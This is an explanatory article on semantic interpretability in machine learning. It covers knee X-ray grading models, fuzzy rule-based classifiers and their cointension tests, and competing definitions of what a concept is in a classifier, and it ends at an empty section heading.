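# Semantic interpretability: explaining a classifier's decisions in the concepts of its domain

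## Classifiers, explanations and the terms people work in

Semantic interpretability is the degree to which someone can accurately explain a model's decisions in concepts its user already understands. The idea belongs to explainable AI, the part of machine learning research that tries to make the outputs of learned models understandable to people. It applies most directly to classifiers, which are programs that sort inputs into a fixed set of categories, such as photographs of birds into species. A learned classifier gets its rule from examples that people have labeled. A training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, often millions of numbers, to make its outputs match those labels as closely as possible, so no one writes the rule or chooses the terms in which it works.

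In medical imaging, for example, the grades for knee osteoarthritis have a meaning in radiologists' own terms before any computer is involved. Radiologists grade the disease, in which cartilage wears away, from 0 to 4 on the Kellgren–Lawrence scale by looking for a few named signs. These include joint space narrowing, in which the gap between the bones closes as cartilage disappears; bone spurs, or osteophytes, which are projections that form along the margins of the joint; and sclerosis, an increase in bone density along the joint line. *U2-BENCH* (2025), a benchmark for AI models that read ultrasound images, describes grade 2 as definite bone spurs and possible narrowing, and grade 4 as large bone spurs, marked narrowing, severe sclerosis and definite deformity.

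*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen et al., 2020) describes a hypothetical radiologist who works with a learned model to grade knee X-rays. She might ask whether the model gave a severe grade because the space between the bones was too narrow, or tell it that the X-ray shows a bone spur and see whether the grade changes. The best models of the time typically didn't support either, because developers trained them end to end, from pixels to grade.

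Such a model receives an X-ray of 224 by 224 pixels as 50,176 brightness values. Successive layers turn these into other numbers, the model's representation of the image, and a final layer turns the representation into a grade. None of the intermediate numbers has a name. Koh and colleagues could not accurately recover the radiologists' signs from weighted sums of the numbers in an ordinary end-to-end model's representation.

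### Following, predicting and having the reason

A radiologist who says she wants to understand this model could mean several things, including that she wants to follow its calculation. AlexNet, an early image classifier, has 62 million parameters, and in principle someone with the full list and enough time could check every multiplication. By doing this, the radiologist would confirm the output but learn nothing about the knee.

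She might want to predict the model's output. *Causal Interpretability for Machine Learning* (2020) credits Kim and colleagues with defining interpretability this way, as the degree to which a human can consistently predict the model's decisions. This is an odd standard for the knee model, because if the model is accurate, a good radiologist can predict its grade by grading the X-ray herself, without knowing how the model arrives at it.

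Or she could want the reason in the terms of her field, such as "This knee is grade 3 because the joint space on the inner side is definitely narrowed; with a normal space it would have been grade 1." Semantic interpretability concerns reasons of this kind, which she can check against the image and dispute with a colleague. She may still be unable to redo the arithmetic, and the reason for one knee's grade is not enough by itself to predict the next knee's grade.

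### Definitions that turn on understandable terms

Researchers have long used the word "interpretability" for all of these. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) complained that much of the field assumed people would know interpretability when they saw it. Starting from a dictionary, they defined a system's interpretability as the possibility of explaining or presenting it "in understandable terms to a human". This definition focuses on the terms and the person, whereas earlier work had often considered only the type of model. But they conceded that a formal definition of explanation remained elusive, and they listed the user's expertise among the factors likely to change which explanations work.

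Zhang, Tiňo and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability*, kept the definition but tightened two parts of it. Explanations should ideally be logical if-then rules, or at least supply the elements from which a person can build such rules. Understandable terms should come from domain knowledge related to the task, or from common knowledge if the task requires no more. By this standard, a rule over narrowing and bone spurs is acceptable even when it is long, but a rule over raw pixel values is not, however short. Size can make a model hard to take in at once, but that is a separate problem from unfamiliar terms. Zhang and colleagues accept this consequence and count the source code of the Linux operating system as interpretable, although it might overwhelm a developer, along with a deep decision tree, provided that its inputs are interpretable.

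Zhang and colleagues' own examples of understandable terms are looser than their definition. For text they list words, and for genetic sequences the recurring patterns that biologists call motifs. For images they list visual concepts such as parts and textures, but also "super pixels", which are patches of the picture. A radiologist may find a bone spur in a patch, but the patch itself is not a term of radiology, so someone who receives a highlighted patch still has to supply the term. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this for feature attribution, the family of methods that give each input element a share of the output. They write that a highlighted region is, strictly speaking, an incomplete explanation until a person has interpreted it.

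In *On the Semantic Interpretability of Artificial Intelligence Models*, Silva, Freitas and Handschuh (2019) used "semantic interpretability" more broadly, for work in several branches of AI that had separately run into the same difficulty. One branch studies word vectors, which represent a word's meaning as a list of numbers computed from the contexts in which the word occurs. The individual numbers often don't correspond to any particular concept. In an example that Silva and colleagues repeat, the dimension on which "pear" has its largest weight is most strongly associated with "action", "records" and "government". Another branch studies topic models, which describe documents by groups of words that tend to occur together. In a comparison of three such models, the one that best predicted unseen documents produced the topics that people found hardest to make sense of. Designers of fuzzy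 logic systems, whose rules use graded everyday words such as "high", had worried for years about whether a word's formal definition in a rule matches the meaning a reader gives it.

Silva and colleagues do not give "semantic interpretability" a single definition, and in places they use it to mean interpretability in general. Their survey is more useful as a record of practice. Builders of fuzzy systems mostly assumed that a design was interpretable if it met certain constraints, and did not test it on people. The organisers of a text-comparison challenge did have people judge the systems' justifications, and the judges objected to numerical similarity scores and to jargon such as "polarity" and "hyponym". Both words are standard terms in linguistics, but the organisers had asked for explanations that suited end users. Anyone who requires explanations to use domain knowledge therefore has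 to specify whose domain.

### Transparency and explanation after the fact

People who agree that a model should be intelligible still disagree about what makes it so. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, separated transparency, which concerns how the model works, from explanation after the fact, which concerns what else one can learn from it. He divided transparency into three kinds. A model is simulatable if a person can take in the whole of it and step through every calculation in reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure, for instance whether it provably converges on a unique solution. Researchers still use this scheme. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), for example, classifies models by the same properties, and still describes interpretability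 as "ill-defined".

Decomposability comes closest to semantic interpretability because it requires inputs that mean something to the reader. Lipton concluded that even simple models can fail this requirement. A linear model, which adds up weighted inputs, often needs heavily engineered inputs to perform as well as a neural network. Its weights then apply to quantities with no intuitive meaning, so the simple sum does little to make the model understandable.

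A "post hoc" explanation, one made after the fact, leaves the model unchanged and adds something such as a sentence, a picture or a set of similar cases. Lipton remarks that if humans are interpretable at all, it is in this sense, since people may decide by one process and explain by another. The developer gives up no accuracy, but nothing ensures that the explanation matches what the model does. He cites a system in which one model chooses actions and a second, trained on human players' explanations, puts the strategy into words. Its sentences may sound right and still misdescribe the decisions. They would then not be faithful, since a faithful explanation describes what the model in fact computes. The same problem could arise with the knee model. A text generator trained on radiologists' reports would learn to write "marked joint space narrowing" under every grade 4, because that is how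 radiologists describe such knees, whatever the grading model had computed.

The other approach is to build the explanation into the model by changing its structure or training. Zhang and colleagues call these methods active, and after-the-fact methods passive. One active method is the concept bottleneck model of Koh and colleagues, which first predicts named signs and then computes the grade from those predictions alone. Silva and colleagues favoured explanation after the fact because a physician looking for evidence for a diagnosis probably won't trace a network's computations, as an engineer tuning it happily would. This is a good argument against giving the physician a table of weights. But it doesn't show that an explanation added later will be faithful, and a developer can also build an explanation into the model in the physician's own terms.

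### Interpretation as a step between two explanations

Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, argued that neural networks already have explanations. Their main case is a network that rates the density of breast tissue on mammograms. Its classification of an image can be deduced from all its weights and connections, the image's numerical values, and the rule that the output is the most probable class. On a standard philosophical account, a sound deduction of an event from laws and facts explains the event, even if the deduction runs to millions of lines. That length makes the explanation harder to understand, and understanding depends partly on the person. Erasmus and colleagues therefore define interpretation as something one does to an explanation to produce another, more understandable one.

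One can make an explanation of a classifier's decisions easier for a doctor to use by narrowing it to a single patient, by replacing the network with a simpler model whose outputs are close to the network's, or by changing the terms of the explanation. Suppose an explanation mentions a variable *v* that is relevant to the classification. Someone investigates the set-up, finds that *v* is radiologically white tissue, and writes those words in place of *v* throughout, which gives the doctor an explanation she can use. Semantic interpretability depends on substitutions of this kind.

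Prasetya, in *ANNs and Unifying Explanations*, objected that the argument overlooks an influential rival theory, which holds that to explain is to unify. Prasetya argued that neural networks are not explainable by that standard. Erasmus and Brunet answered that they are, and that interpretability methods can themselves help to unify. The dispute matters little to the radiologist, since a list of weights is no use to her whoever is right.

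The substitution matters much more. If *v* responded both to white tissue and to the white letters that technicians place at the edge of the film, writing "white tissue" for *v* would make the explanation easier to understand but false. Erasmus and colleagues hold that an explanation must map accurately onto the world, and they ask for some justification before one phenomenon is substituted for another, but they say little about how to obtain it. Graziani, Dutkiewicz and colleagues (2022), in *A global taxonomy of interpretable AI*, point to a stricter standard from mathematical logic, where interpreting one theory in another means translating it so that every theorem stays valid. Palacio, Lucieri and colleagues (2021), in *XAI Handbook*, add that the terms the reader knows must match those the explainer uses when assigning meaning.

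### What a full account must answer

Anyone who gives the radiologist a reason in her own terms should be able to tell her what the concept is, whether its name fits what the model computes, whether the decision depends on it, and how one would know. *Knee-xRAI* (Irfan, Khatim and colleagues, 2026) shows how hard each of these is. It describes a knee grader that measures narrowing, bone spurs and sclerosis separately and condenses them into 50 numbers. One version uses only these numbers, while the version meant for deployment adds 768 more that a neural network computes directly from the image. On a scale of agreement with the reference grades where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, the version with only named measurements reached 0.63 and the combined version 0.84, so a good part of the accuracy comes from unnamed information.

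Narrowing is already hard to define as a concept. In Irfan and colleagues' system, it is a distance in pixels, which the software compares with a healthy reference. In the clinic, readers judge it largely by eye, and this is one of several judgements that go into a grade. *ClinNet* (2026), another study of knee grading, notes that readers disagree with each other and with their own earlier readings, particularly in early disease, where the changes are subtle and poorly defined. Radiologists may therefore have no single concept of narrowing for the model to match.

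How closely the system's use of a term matches the specialists' varies across the joint. On 75 test images per site, the system's bone spur grades agreed moderately with the specialists' for the inner side of the thigh bone (0.58 on the same kind of scale) but hardly at all for the outer side (0.10). When an explanation cites a bone spur on the outer side, it is therefore using the term for something a radiologist would mostly not recognise as one.

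Irfan and colleagues set the narrowing measurements to zero and ran the combined version again. The share of grade 4 knees that it graded correctly fell from 88% to 0%, and of grade 3 knees from 76% to 19%, so severe grades clearly depend on measured narrowing. Removing the bone spur or sclerosis measurements changed overall agreement by less than 0.01. Irfan and colleagues interpret the whole pattern as reflecting the scale's diagnostic logic. That seems generous, because definite bone spurs mark grade 2 in the wording of *U2-BENCH*. The combined version may make little use of bone spurs, or it may pick them up from the image through its 768 unnamed numbers, and removing the measurements cannot show which.

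Other designs report the signs without making the grade depend on them. Tiulpin and Saarakkala (2020), in *Automatic Grading of Individual Knee Osteoarthritis Features in Plain Radiographs*, trained networks to predict the overall grade and separate grades for individual signs from the same image. Koh and colleagues point out that in a model with parallel outputs, editing a predicted sign does not change the final prediction. A bone spur listed beside a grade may be a correct finding but not part of the reason for the grade.

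Checking such measurements ultimately depends on human judgement. Irfan and colleagues checked theirs against labels from sets of 400 to 500 images, which two orthopaedic specialists reviewed independently. No one measured how closely the two specialists agreed, because resources were lacking.

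## Why a readable model can still be misread

A model made of a few short rules is easy to read, but readers can still misunderstand it if a word in the rules doesn't mean what they think it means. In Irfan and colleagues' knee grader, a "bone spur" on the outer side of the joint was mostly not what specialists would call one. Researchers therefore distinguish structural interpretability, which depends on how many rules a model has and how long their conditions are, from semantic interpretability, which depends on what the words stand for. The distinction is easiest to see in models that consist entirely of rules, because the explanation and the model are the same text, so a patient reader can misunderstand only what the text means.

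### Michalski's comprehensibility postulate

Michalski proposed the "comprehensibility postulate", a standard for what computer programs learn from examples, in *A Theory and Methodology of Inductive Learning* (1983). Alonso, Castiello and Mencar quote it in full in *Interpretability of Fuzzy Systems* and build their own account on it.

Under the postulate, a program's results should be symbolic descriptions, made of terms and connectives instead of bare numbers. Alonso and colleagues conclude that a neural network does not meet this standard unless someone processes its results further.

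The descriptions should also be "semantically and structurally similar to those a human expert might produce" from the same cases. Structural similarity concerns form. A radiologist would probably write a handful of rules with two or three conditions each, not 400 rules with twenty. Semantic similarity requires that "narrow" in the program's rules covers roughly the knees she would call narrow. Because the comparison is with what an expert *might* write, a rule that no expert has thought of yet can still qualify. The postulate doesn't specify how to measure either similarity.

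Each component of the description should be a single "chunk" that one can interpret directly in natural language. Psychologists use "chunk" for whatever a person holds in short-term memory as one item. "Marked joint space narrowing" is one chunk for a radiologist but several for a patient who has to work out each word. The description should also integrate quantitative and qualitative concepts, so that a word such as "narrow" has a definite connection to a distance in millimetres.

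Alonso and colleagues divide interpretability into readability and comprehensibility, the same distinction the postulate makes. Readability depends on how much a person has to hold in mind, and one can estimate it by counting rules and conditions without knowing what any term means. Comprehensibility depends on the model's content, which these counts do not measure.

### How a fuzzy classifier connects words to numbers

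Designers of fuzzy rule-based classifiers try to meet the postulate directly, using rules like "If the joint space is narrow and the bone spur is large, the grade is severe." The words "narrow" and "large" are linguistic terms, and each has a membership function, a curve that gives the degree, between 0 and 1, to which the term applies to each possible measurement. The range of measurements together with these degrees is a fuzzy set. The degree for "narrow" might be 1 up to 2 millimetres and then fall steadily to 0 at 5 millimetres, so that a joint space of 3 millimetres is narrow to degree 0.67. An ordinary threshold at 3 millimetres would put joint spaces of 2.9 and 3.1 millimetres in opposite categories, whereas the curve gives them nearly equal degrees.

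To apply a rule, the classifier combines the degrees to which its conditions are met. If the joint space is narrow to degree 0.67 and the spur is large to degree 0.4, two common methods are to take the smaller number, so the rule "fires" with strength 0.4, or to multiply the two, which gives 0.27. In the simplest design, the rule that fires most strongly determines the class.

For about 25 years after Lotfi Zadeh introduced fuzzy sets in 1965, experts mostly wrote the rules and drew the curves themselves. Researchers took interpretability for granted, and Alonso and colleagues find few publications about it from that period. In the 1990s designers turned to algorithms that learned rules and curves from data. Accuracy rose, but the rules became extremely complicated, and some researchers began to argue that being fuzzy does not by itself make a model interpretable. A learning algorithm can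 also change what a rule means without changing its wording, which is harder to notice than complexity. For example, it can slide the curve for "narrow" along the scale until it peaks at 6 millimetres, if this improves accuracy, and the printed rule will stay the same.

*Interpretability assessment of fuzzy knowledge bases* (Mencar, Castiello and Fanelli, 2011) distinguishes a model's explicit semantics, which its curves and other formal settings define, from its implicit semantics, which its words convey to a reader. Zadeh coined the term "cointension" for agreement between the two, where a word refers to almost the same things in the model as it does in the reader's mind. The mathematics doesn't ensure this agreement. Alonso and colleagues point out that terms can in principle be assigned to fuzzy sets arbitrarily, as long as the same term always goes with the same set, so the knee classifier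 would give the same results if its designer replaced "narrow" with "purple" throughout.

Many designers have tried to protect the meaning of terms by restricting the curves that define them. In Alonso and colleagues' list of restrictions, every term should apply fully to at least one value, and any value between two that satisfy a term should satisfy it too. The terms for one quantity should keep their natural order, overlap only in part and together cover the whole range. Each quantity should have at most nine terms, and usually three to five. In *Interpretability of Linguistic Variables* (2005), Bodenhofer and Bauer objected that such assumptions about shape and overlap were rather heuristic, and tried to define interpretability formally.

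The restrictions exclude nonsensical definitions, such as a "narrow" that covers gaps of 1 and 4 millimetres but not 2. They are less effective at excluding a well-shaped curve in the wrong place. For example, shifting "low", "medium" and "high" body temperature upward together by two degrees would preserve their order, shape and overlap. Only the requirement that certain terms apply fully at special values, such as typical human body temperature, addresses this problem, and it helps only on scales that have such values.

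### Testing rules against ordinary logic

Measuring cointension directly would require a record of what the reader means by each word, and Mencar and colleagues accept that this knowledge is hard to get from people. But fuzzy rules look like logical statements, so any reader can be expected to reason with them as if the basic laws of logic held. Mencar and colleagues call these laws the "logical view" and instead test whether the classifier conforms to them.

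Mencar, Castiello and Fanelli (2009), in *A Logic-Based Approach for Evaluating Interpretability of Fuzzy Rule-Based Classifiers*, test whether a classifier's rules can be read as logic. They treat each rule as a row in a truth table, in which a term either applies or doesn't. They then shorten the table with a variant of the Quine–McCluskey algorithm, a standard method for finding the shortest logically equivalent formula. They build new fuzzy rules from the shortened table and compare their accuracy with that of the original rules. If the accuracy is similar, they count the classifier as interpretable in this respect. If it differs significantly, the original rules can't be read as logic, and the words attached to them may not be meaningful.

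Take a classifier with two rules:

- If X is low and Y is high, class 1.
- If X is not low and Y is high, class 1.

It assigns everything else to class 2. Writing L for "X is low" and H for "Y is high", the condition for class 1 is

(L and H) or (not-L and H) = (L or not-L) and H = H.

X must be either low or not low, so its value makes no difference, and the two rules reduce to "If Y is high, class 1." Anyone who read the original two rules would draw the same conclusion.

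Now suppose that X runs from 0 to 10 and that training has given "low" and "not low" separate curves, with "low" fading out at 4 and "not low" beginning at 6. When X is 5, neither rule fires, and the classifier falls back on class 2 however high Y is. Suppose also that 40 of 100 test cases have a high Y and an X outside the gap between 4 and 6, and belong to class 1. The other 60 belong to class 2, of which 20 have a high Y and an X inside the gap, and 40 have a Y that is not high. The original rules classify all 100 correctly. The shortened rule puts the 20 gap cases in class 1, so accuracy falls to 80%. A drop this large shows that the classifier was relying on values of X that are neither low nor not low, which should be impossible given the ordinary meaning of those words.

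The same discrepancy can arise even when the curves have no faults. Suppose "not low" is the exact complement of "low", we add the rule "If Y is not high, class 2", and X is low to degree 0.5 while Y is high to degree 0.6. If the classifier multiplies degrees, each rule for class 1 fires with strength 0.3 and the rule for class 2 fires with strength 0.4, so class 2 wins. After the reduction, "If Y is high, class 1" fires with strength 0.6, so class 1 wins. If the classifier took the smaller degree instead of multiplying, the original rules for class 1 would each fire with strength 0.5, and class 1 would win both before and after the reduction. The logical test can detect the problem in both examples, but a check of the curves would find only the gap in the earlier one, because the fault here lies in how the classifier computes "and".

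Mencar and colleagues illustrated the method in 2009 with one classifier that passed and one that failed. A companion paper, *Interpretability Assessment of Fuzzy Rule-Based Classifiers* (Mencar, Castiello and Fanelli, 2009), used it to find a lack of interpretability in a simple rule base. The 2011 study gives stronger evidence because it tested existing classifiers, which different learning methods had produced from one well-known benchmark dataset. Some of them failed even though they counted as interpretable by structural standards. Results from a single dataset cannot show how common such failures are, but they refute the assumption that a small set of short rules is safe to read.

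*Assessment of semantic cointension of fuzzy rule-based classifiers in a medical context* (Castiello, Fanelli and Mencar, 2011) applied the idea to the prognosis of immunoglobulin A nephropathy, a kidney disease. It again started from classifiers with a highly interpretable structure, and concluded that the method can assess meaning while taking the whole inference process into account. Designers can also aim to pass the test from the start. *Design of fuzzy rule-based classifiers with semantic cointension* (Mencar, Castiello and Fanelli, 2011) combined a program that extracts rules from data with a fast logic minimiser. The resulting classifiers were accurate, conformed to the logical view and were simple enough to read. *Multi-objective design of highly interpretable fuzzy rule-based classifiers with semantic cointension* (Cannone, Alonso and Magdalena, 2011) made cointension one of several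 design goals.

Departures from logic seem to be linked to how many rules fire at once. In *An empirical study on interpretability indexes through multi-objective evolutionary algorithms* (2011), a search that lowered the average number of firing rules also lowered the Logical View Index, which measures how far a rule base departs from logical laws, but lowering the index did not reliably reduce the number of firing rules. The multiplication example suggests a reason. The classifier went wrong where both rules for class 1 were half active. If X had been clearly low, only one of them would have fired and the result would have agreed with logic. But counting firing rules would not have exposed the gap, because no rule fires there.

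### What logic cannot check

If someone swaps "low" and "high" everywhere in a rule base but leaves the curves alone, the truth table keeps its form, the minimiser shortens it in the same way, and both accuracies stay the same. A classifier can therefore get a perfect result with every term misnamed, because logic constrains how terms relate to one another but not what they refer to. In their paper on design, Mencar and colleagues call cointension a necessary condition for interpretability and acknowledge that the logical view captures it only in part.

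The test is also uninformative when logic cannot shorten the rules. The new rule base is then identical to the old one, so their accuracies are equal and the classifier passes automatically. This is a problem for small rule bases, which may contain little to simplify. A fall in accuracy depends on the data as well as on the meaning of the terms. In the gap example, accuracy would not have fallen if no test case had been between 4 and 6.

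The test may be too strict for readers who know how the classifier combines degrees of membership. Fuzzy sets exist because many things are neither clearly low nor clearly not low, so these readers might not expect X to drop out of the rules. But a physician who receives the rules in ordinary English has no reason to suspect that "and" means multiplication.

In *A preliminary study to apply the Quine McCluskey algorithm*, Jara, Gonzalez and Perez (2020) applied the same minimisation to fuzzy rules that an algorithm had learned. They wanted fewer rules without greatly altering accuracy, and were not interested in what the rules meant. For them a large fall in accuracy would be a drawback of simplifying, whereas Mencar and colleagues treat it as evidence that the original rules would mislead.

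Mencar and Castiello, in *Descriptive Stability of Fuzzy Rule-Based Systems*, later proposed a different check. A learning method applied repeatedly to the same phenomenon should produce rule bases that give almost the same explanations. This check would expose a label such as "low" whose meaning changes between training runs, but not one whose meaning is consistently wrong. Nguyen and Alonso (2017), in *Looking for a real-world-semantics-based approach to the interpretability of fuzzy systems*, addressed the problem more directly. They argued that earlier studies had concentrated on the relation between the model and its user, and proposed examining how the words and components of a fuzzy system correspond to structures in the real world.

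### Counting parts and comparing meanings

*Interpretability of Linguistic Fuzzy Rule-Based Systems* (Gacto, Alcalá and Herrera, 2011) classifies proposed interpretability measures by whether they assess complexity or semantics, and by whether they apply to the rules or to the fuzzy sets that define the terms.

| | Rules | Terms and their fuzzy sets |
|---|---|---|
| **Complexity** | Number of rules; number of conditions | Number of membership functions; number of input features |
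| **Semantics** | Absence of contradictory rules; number of rules that fire at once; cointension | Coverage of the range; full membership somewhere; terms easy to tell apart; degrees that add up to about 1; closeness to the user's own curves |

Most of the work that Gacto and colleagues reviewed used the complexity measures, and they found no widely accepted measure of semantics. Researchers also disagreed about what the semantic measures were. Gacto and colleagues define cointension as how closely the model's input–output behaviour matches that of the thing modelled, which is nearly a definition of accuracy. Mencar and colleagues instead compare the model with what its reader understands. An accurate classifier with swapped labels would therefore be cointensive under the first definition but not the second.

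Many of the measures in the semantic row don't involve the reader either. A program can compute from the curves alone whether two terms are easy to tell apart. The exception is the comparison with curves that the user has supplied or already accepted. Alonso and colleagues describe one such index, by Gacto and others, which scores how far training has displaced each curve, how much it has changed the curve's shape, and how similar the areas under the old and new curves are. The index is the geometric mean of the three scores (the cube root of their product), so one very bad score lowers it sharply even when the other two are good. It could detect that the curve for "narrow" has moved to 6 millimetres. But someone first has to obtain a curve that represents what the user means, and the logical test was meant to avoid that step.

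Pota, Esposito and De Pietro (2016) later defined separate indexes for readability and semantic interpretability in *Interpretability Indexes for Fuzzy Classification in Cognitive Systems*. Experiments can test whether such indexes reflect what people understand. In a user study by Pontoizeau, Caillière and colleagues (2025), reported in *Assessing the Interpretability of Fuzzy Rule Bases*, some published criteria helped significantly, while others mattered less than expected.

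### Models without foreign terms

In *Survey of Explainable Machine Learning with Visual and Granular Methods beyond Quasi-explanations*, Kovalerchuk, Ahmad and Teredesai (2020) require a model to be described only in terms of the domain's ontology, the concepts that the field itself recognises. Distances, weights and hidden layers are foreign to medicine, and Kovalerchuk and colleagues call an explanation that relies on them a "quasi-explanation". Such an explanation may satisfy a data scientist, but the physician may still regard the model as a black box.

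Even a model expressed entirely in the domain's terms is, on this account, only *explainable*, meaning that the expert understands what it means and how to apply it to new cases. It becomes *explained* when she accepts it both because it is accurate enough and because it fits knowledge from beyond the dataset. For example, a rule with three meaningful conditions may predict well even though she has no idea why it should work.

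Kovalerchuk and colleagues apply the standard to linear models, which many textbooks treat as the clearest case of interpretability. A linear diagnostic model might add a weighted blood pressure to a weighted temperature, but that sum is not a medical concept. The weights are also hard to interpret, because their sizes depend on the units of measurement. If a model gives length a weight of 0.3 per decimetre and mass a weight of 1 per kilogram, mass looks more important. Measuring length in metres instead changes its weight to 3, which makes length look more important, though every prediction stays the same.

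Kovalerchuk and colleagues address this by approximating the line between two classes with a staircase and turning each step into a rule, such as "if the length is between these limits and the mass between those, class 1." The expert sees only the rule that covers her case, in ordinary units. This works if the rules replace the linear model. If they are used alongside it, they will misstate its decision for some cases near the boundary, where the staircase and the line disagree. Kovalerchuk and colleagues raise the same objection to decision trees that others fit to a neural network's outputs.

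Medicine has adopted a few sums of unlike quantities, so the ban on them also needs qualifying. The Apgar score for newborns adds points for heart rate, breathing, muscle tone, reflexes and skin colour, and delivery room staff use the total as a concept in its own right. Kovalerchuk and colleagues allow for this by excluding terms that have no meaning in the domain *yet*.

Domain words can themselves cause misunderstandings. For a decision tree branch with 50 numerical conditions, Kovalerchuk and colleagues suggest replacing the inequalities with a description in words, such as "a large light object", and then perhaps naming a typical example, such as a bucket. Each step makes the branch easier to remember but its meaning less certain. Buckets are also hollow and have handles, and the branch may contain no condition about either. A ban on foreign terms would allow this description, as well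 as a definition of "narrow" that peaks at 6 millimetres, because it restricts which words are used but not what they mean.

Kovalerchuk and colleagues describe a procedure from earlier work in radiology that does address what a model's rules mean. A radiologist wrote classification rules using words such as "large", a program separately learned rules with numerical thresholds from data, and the radiologist then judged whether the two sets were consistent. The procedure needs an expert with settled views. Kovalerchuk and colleagues leave open what an explanation should be in a domain with little theory (their example is predicting the ratings of new films) or in one where experts disagree widely.

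A model of film preferences can meet one of Kovalerchuk and colleagues' two standards without meeting the other. A rule such as "viewers who liked this director's last two films will like the new one" uses only terms from the domain, so the model is explainable. But it can hardly become explained, because there is little theory of taste for it to agree with. This need not count against the model. Kovalerchuk and colleagues note that empirical discoveries often come before theory, and cite Kepler's law of planetary motion, which astronomers could state in their own terms well before anyone could say why it held. In a field with little theory, one can still require familiar terms, but expert acceptance provides much less of a check.

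Disagreement among experts is harder to accommodate, because it affects the terms themselves. Kovalerchuk and colleagues mention a doctor who is sure that high blood pressure matters to heart disease but much less sure where "high" begins. Suppose one radiologist calls a joint space narrow below 4 millimetres and another below 3. A model that draws the line at 4 matches the first radiologist's usage but misleads the second about every knee between 3 and 4. The outcome of the consistency check then depends on which of them wrote the expert rules. Radiology's ontology contains the word "narrow" but does not settle the dispute. The designer can print the boundary with the word, as in "narrow (under 4 millimetres)", so that the second radiologist sees that she uses the word differently. For fuzzy classifiers, *Crisp complexity of fuzzy classifiers* (2025) covers the translation into rules with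 sharp boundaries. For a sign such as sclerosis, which radiologists judge largely by eye, there may be no agreed figure to print.

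## What counts as a concept, and whose concept it is

Two radiologists who disagree about where "narrow" begins may still agree about what narrowing is. Whether they share a concept depends on how "concept" is defined. Researchers who look for concepts in classifiers use at least five definitions, often without saying which, and a classifier can have the concept "bone spur" under one definition and lack it under another.

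### Five notions of "bone spur"

In *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, Räz (2023) distinguishes a concept's extension from its meaning, or intension. The extension of "bone spur" is the set of all bone spurs. The meaning includes what a person can infer from the term, for example that a bone spur consists of bone and grows at the margin of a joint. People rely on the meaning when they label X-rays, but a training algorithm receives only the labeled X-rays, which show a small part of the extension.

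One can also treat a concept as an ability. Räz does this to avoid assuming that a network needs consciousness or mental states to have concepts. Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, likewise describes what concepts do and leaves open what they are. Someone who has learned a concept can judge fairly well whether it applies to a new case, and can perform tasks that depend on it. A child who has learned addition can do sums she has never seen. The ability comes in degrees, since she may add positive numbers correctly but fail with negative ones.

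Other researchers define concepts through the mathematics of a network. A representation of 768 numbers is a point in a space with 768 dimensions. Suppose someone had pairs of X-rays that differed only in whether the knee had a bone spur. Writing f(x) for the representation of an X-ray x, "bone spur" is a direction in this space if a single shift v satisfies

f(X-ray with spur) = f(X-ray without spur) + v

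for every pair. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) sets out conditions of this kind and describes each input as the product of underlying factors, x = g(z₁, …, zₖ). For a knee X-ray the factors might include the size of a spur, the density of the bone and the angle of the leg. A concept can then simply be one of the factors that generate the data, whether or not anyone has a name for it.

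| Notion | "Bone spur" is | A classifier has it if |
|---|---|---|
| Extension | all the bone spurs there are | one of its scores picks out the knees that have them |
| Intension | what being a bone spur involves | that score also relates correctly to other concepts, such as "bone" and "joint margin" |
| Ability | a skill in sorting and inferring | it sorts new knees competently and uses the result as a person with the concept would |
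| Direction | a constant shift in the representation | adding a spur to any X-ray moves the representation in the same way |
| Generating factor | a property of the knee that helps to produce the X-ray | part of its representation varies with that property and with no other |

A classifier can meet one of these conditions without meeting the others. For example, its representation may contain a direction for bone spurs that the final layer doesn't use, so the grade doesn't depend on them.

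Some concepts have no single direction. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) report in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. They argue that a claim about directions is well defined only if it specifies the model, the place in the model, the definition of the concept and the dataset. *Learning Interpretable Concepts* (2024) defines a concept more loosely, as a flat region of the space, such as all the points where certain weighted sums have fixed values. It aims to recover only the concepts someone wants, not every factor behind the data.

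### Sentences and objects that determine each other

Formal concept analysis, which Rudolf Wille introduced in 1981, defines a concept by its extension and its meaning together. Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025) use it in *Foundations of Interpretable Models* to define a concept in an interpretable model. They begin with a set of objects and a set of sentences, where each sentence is true or false of each object. For any set of sentences T, β(T) is the set of objects that satisfy every sentence in T. For any set of objects M, γ(M) is the set of sentences true of every object in M. T and M form a concept if each determines the other, so that M = β(T) and T = γ(M).

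Here is a small example with four knees:

| | Has a bone spur | Has a narrow joint space | Has sclerosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knee A | yes | yes | yes |
| Knee B | yes | yes | no |
| Knee C | no | yes | no |
| Knee D | no | no | no |

The sentence "has a bone spur" is true of knees A and B, but so is "has a narrow joint space". If we start with the first sentence, find the knees it is true of, and then collect every sentence true of all those knees, we get both sentences. "Has a bone spur" therefore does not form a concept by itself in this table, but the two sentences together with knees A and B do.

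A fifth knee, E, has a bone spur, a normal joint space and no sclerosis. With E added, "has a bone spur" forms a concept, because it is the only sentence true of all of A, B and E. It did not form one before because none of the four original knees had a bone spur without narrowing, so a classifier trained on them could have learned either "bone spur" or "bone spur with narrowing".

Barbiero and colleagues' example uses coloured digits, and "red" passes the test. They also present "red" combined with "zero" as a concept, but by their definition it isn't one, because every zero in their table is also even, so "even" would have to be added to the list. The definition treats the zeros and the four knees alike, although a knee with a spur and a normal joint space was only missing from the table, while an odd zero is impossible. A person who knows what the words mean can tell the two cases apart,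 but the table doesn't contain that information.

When it is uncertain whether a concept applies, Barbiero and colleagues replace yes and no with a probability, such as 0.9 that an object is red. A concept map is a function that scores how far a concept applies to an input, for a model or for a person. The score can express doubt about whether the concept applies, as Barbiero and colleagues' probability does, but a fuzzy classifier's degree for "narrow" does not express such doubt.

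### Basketballs, apples and airplanes

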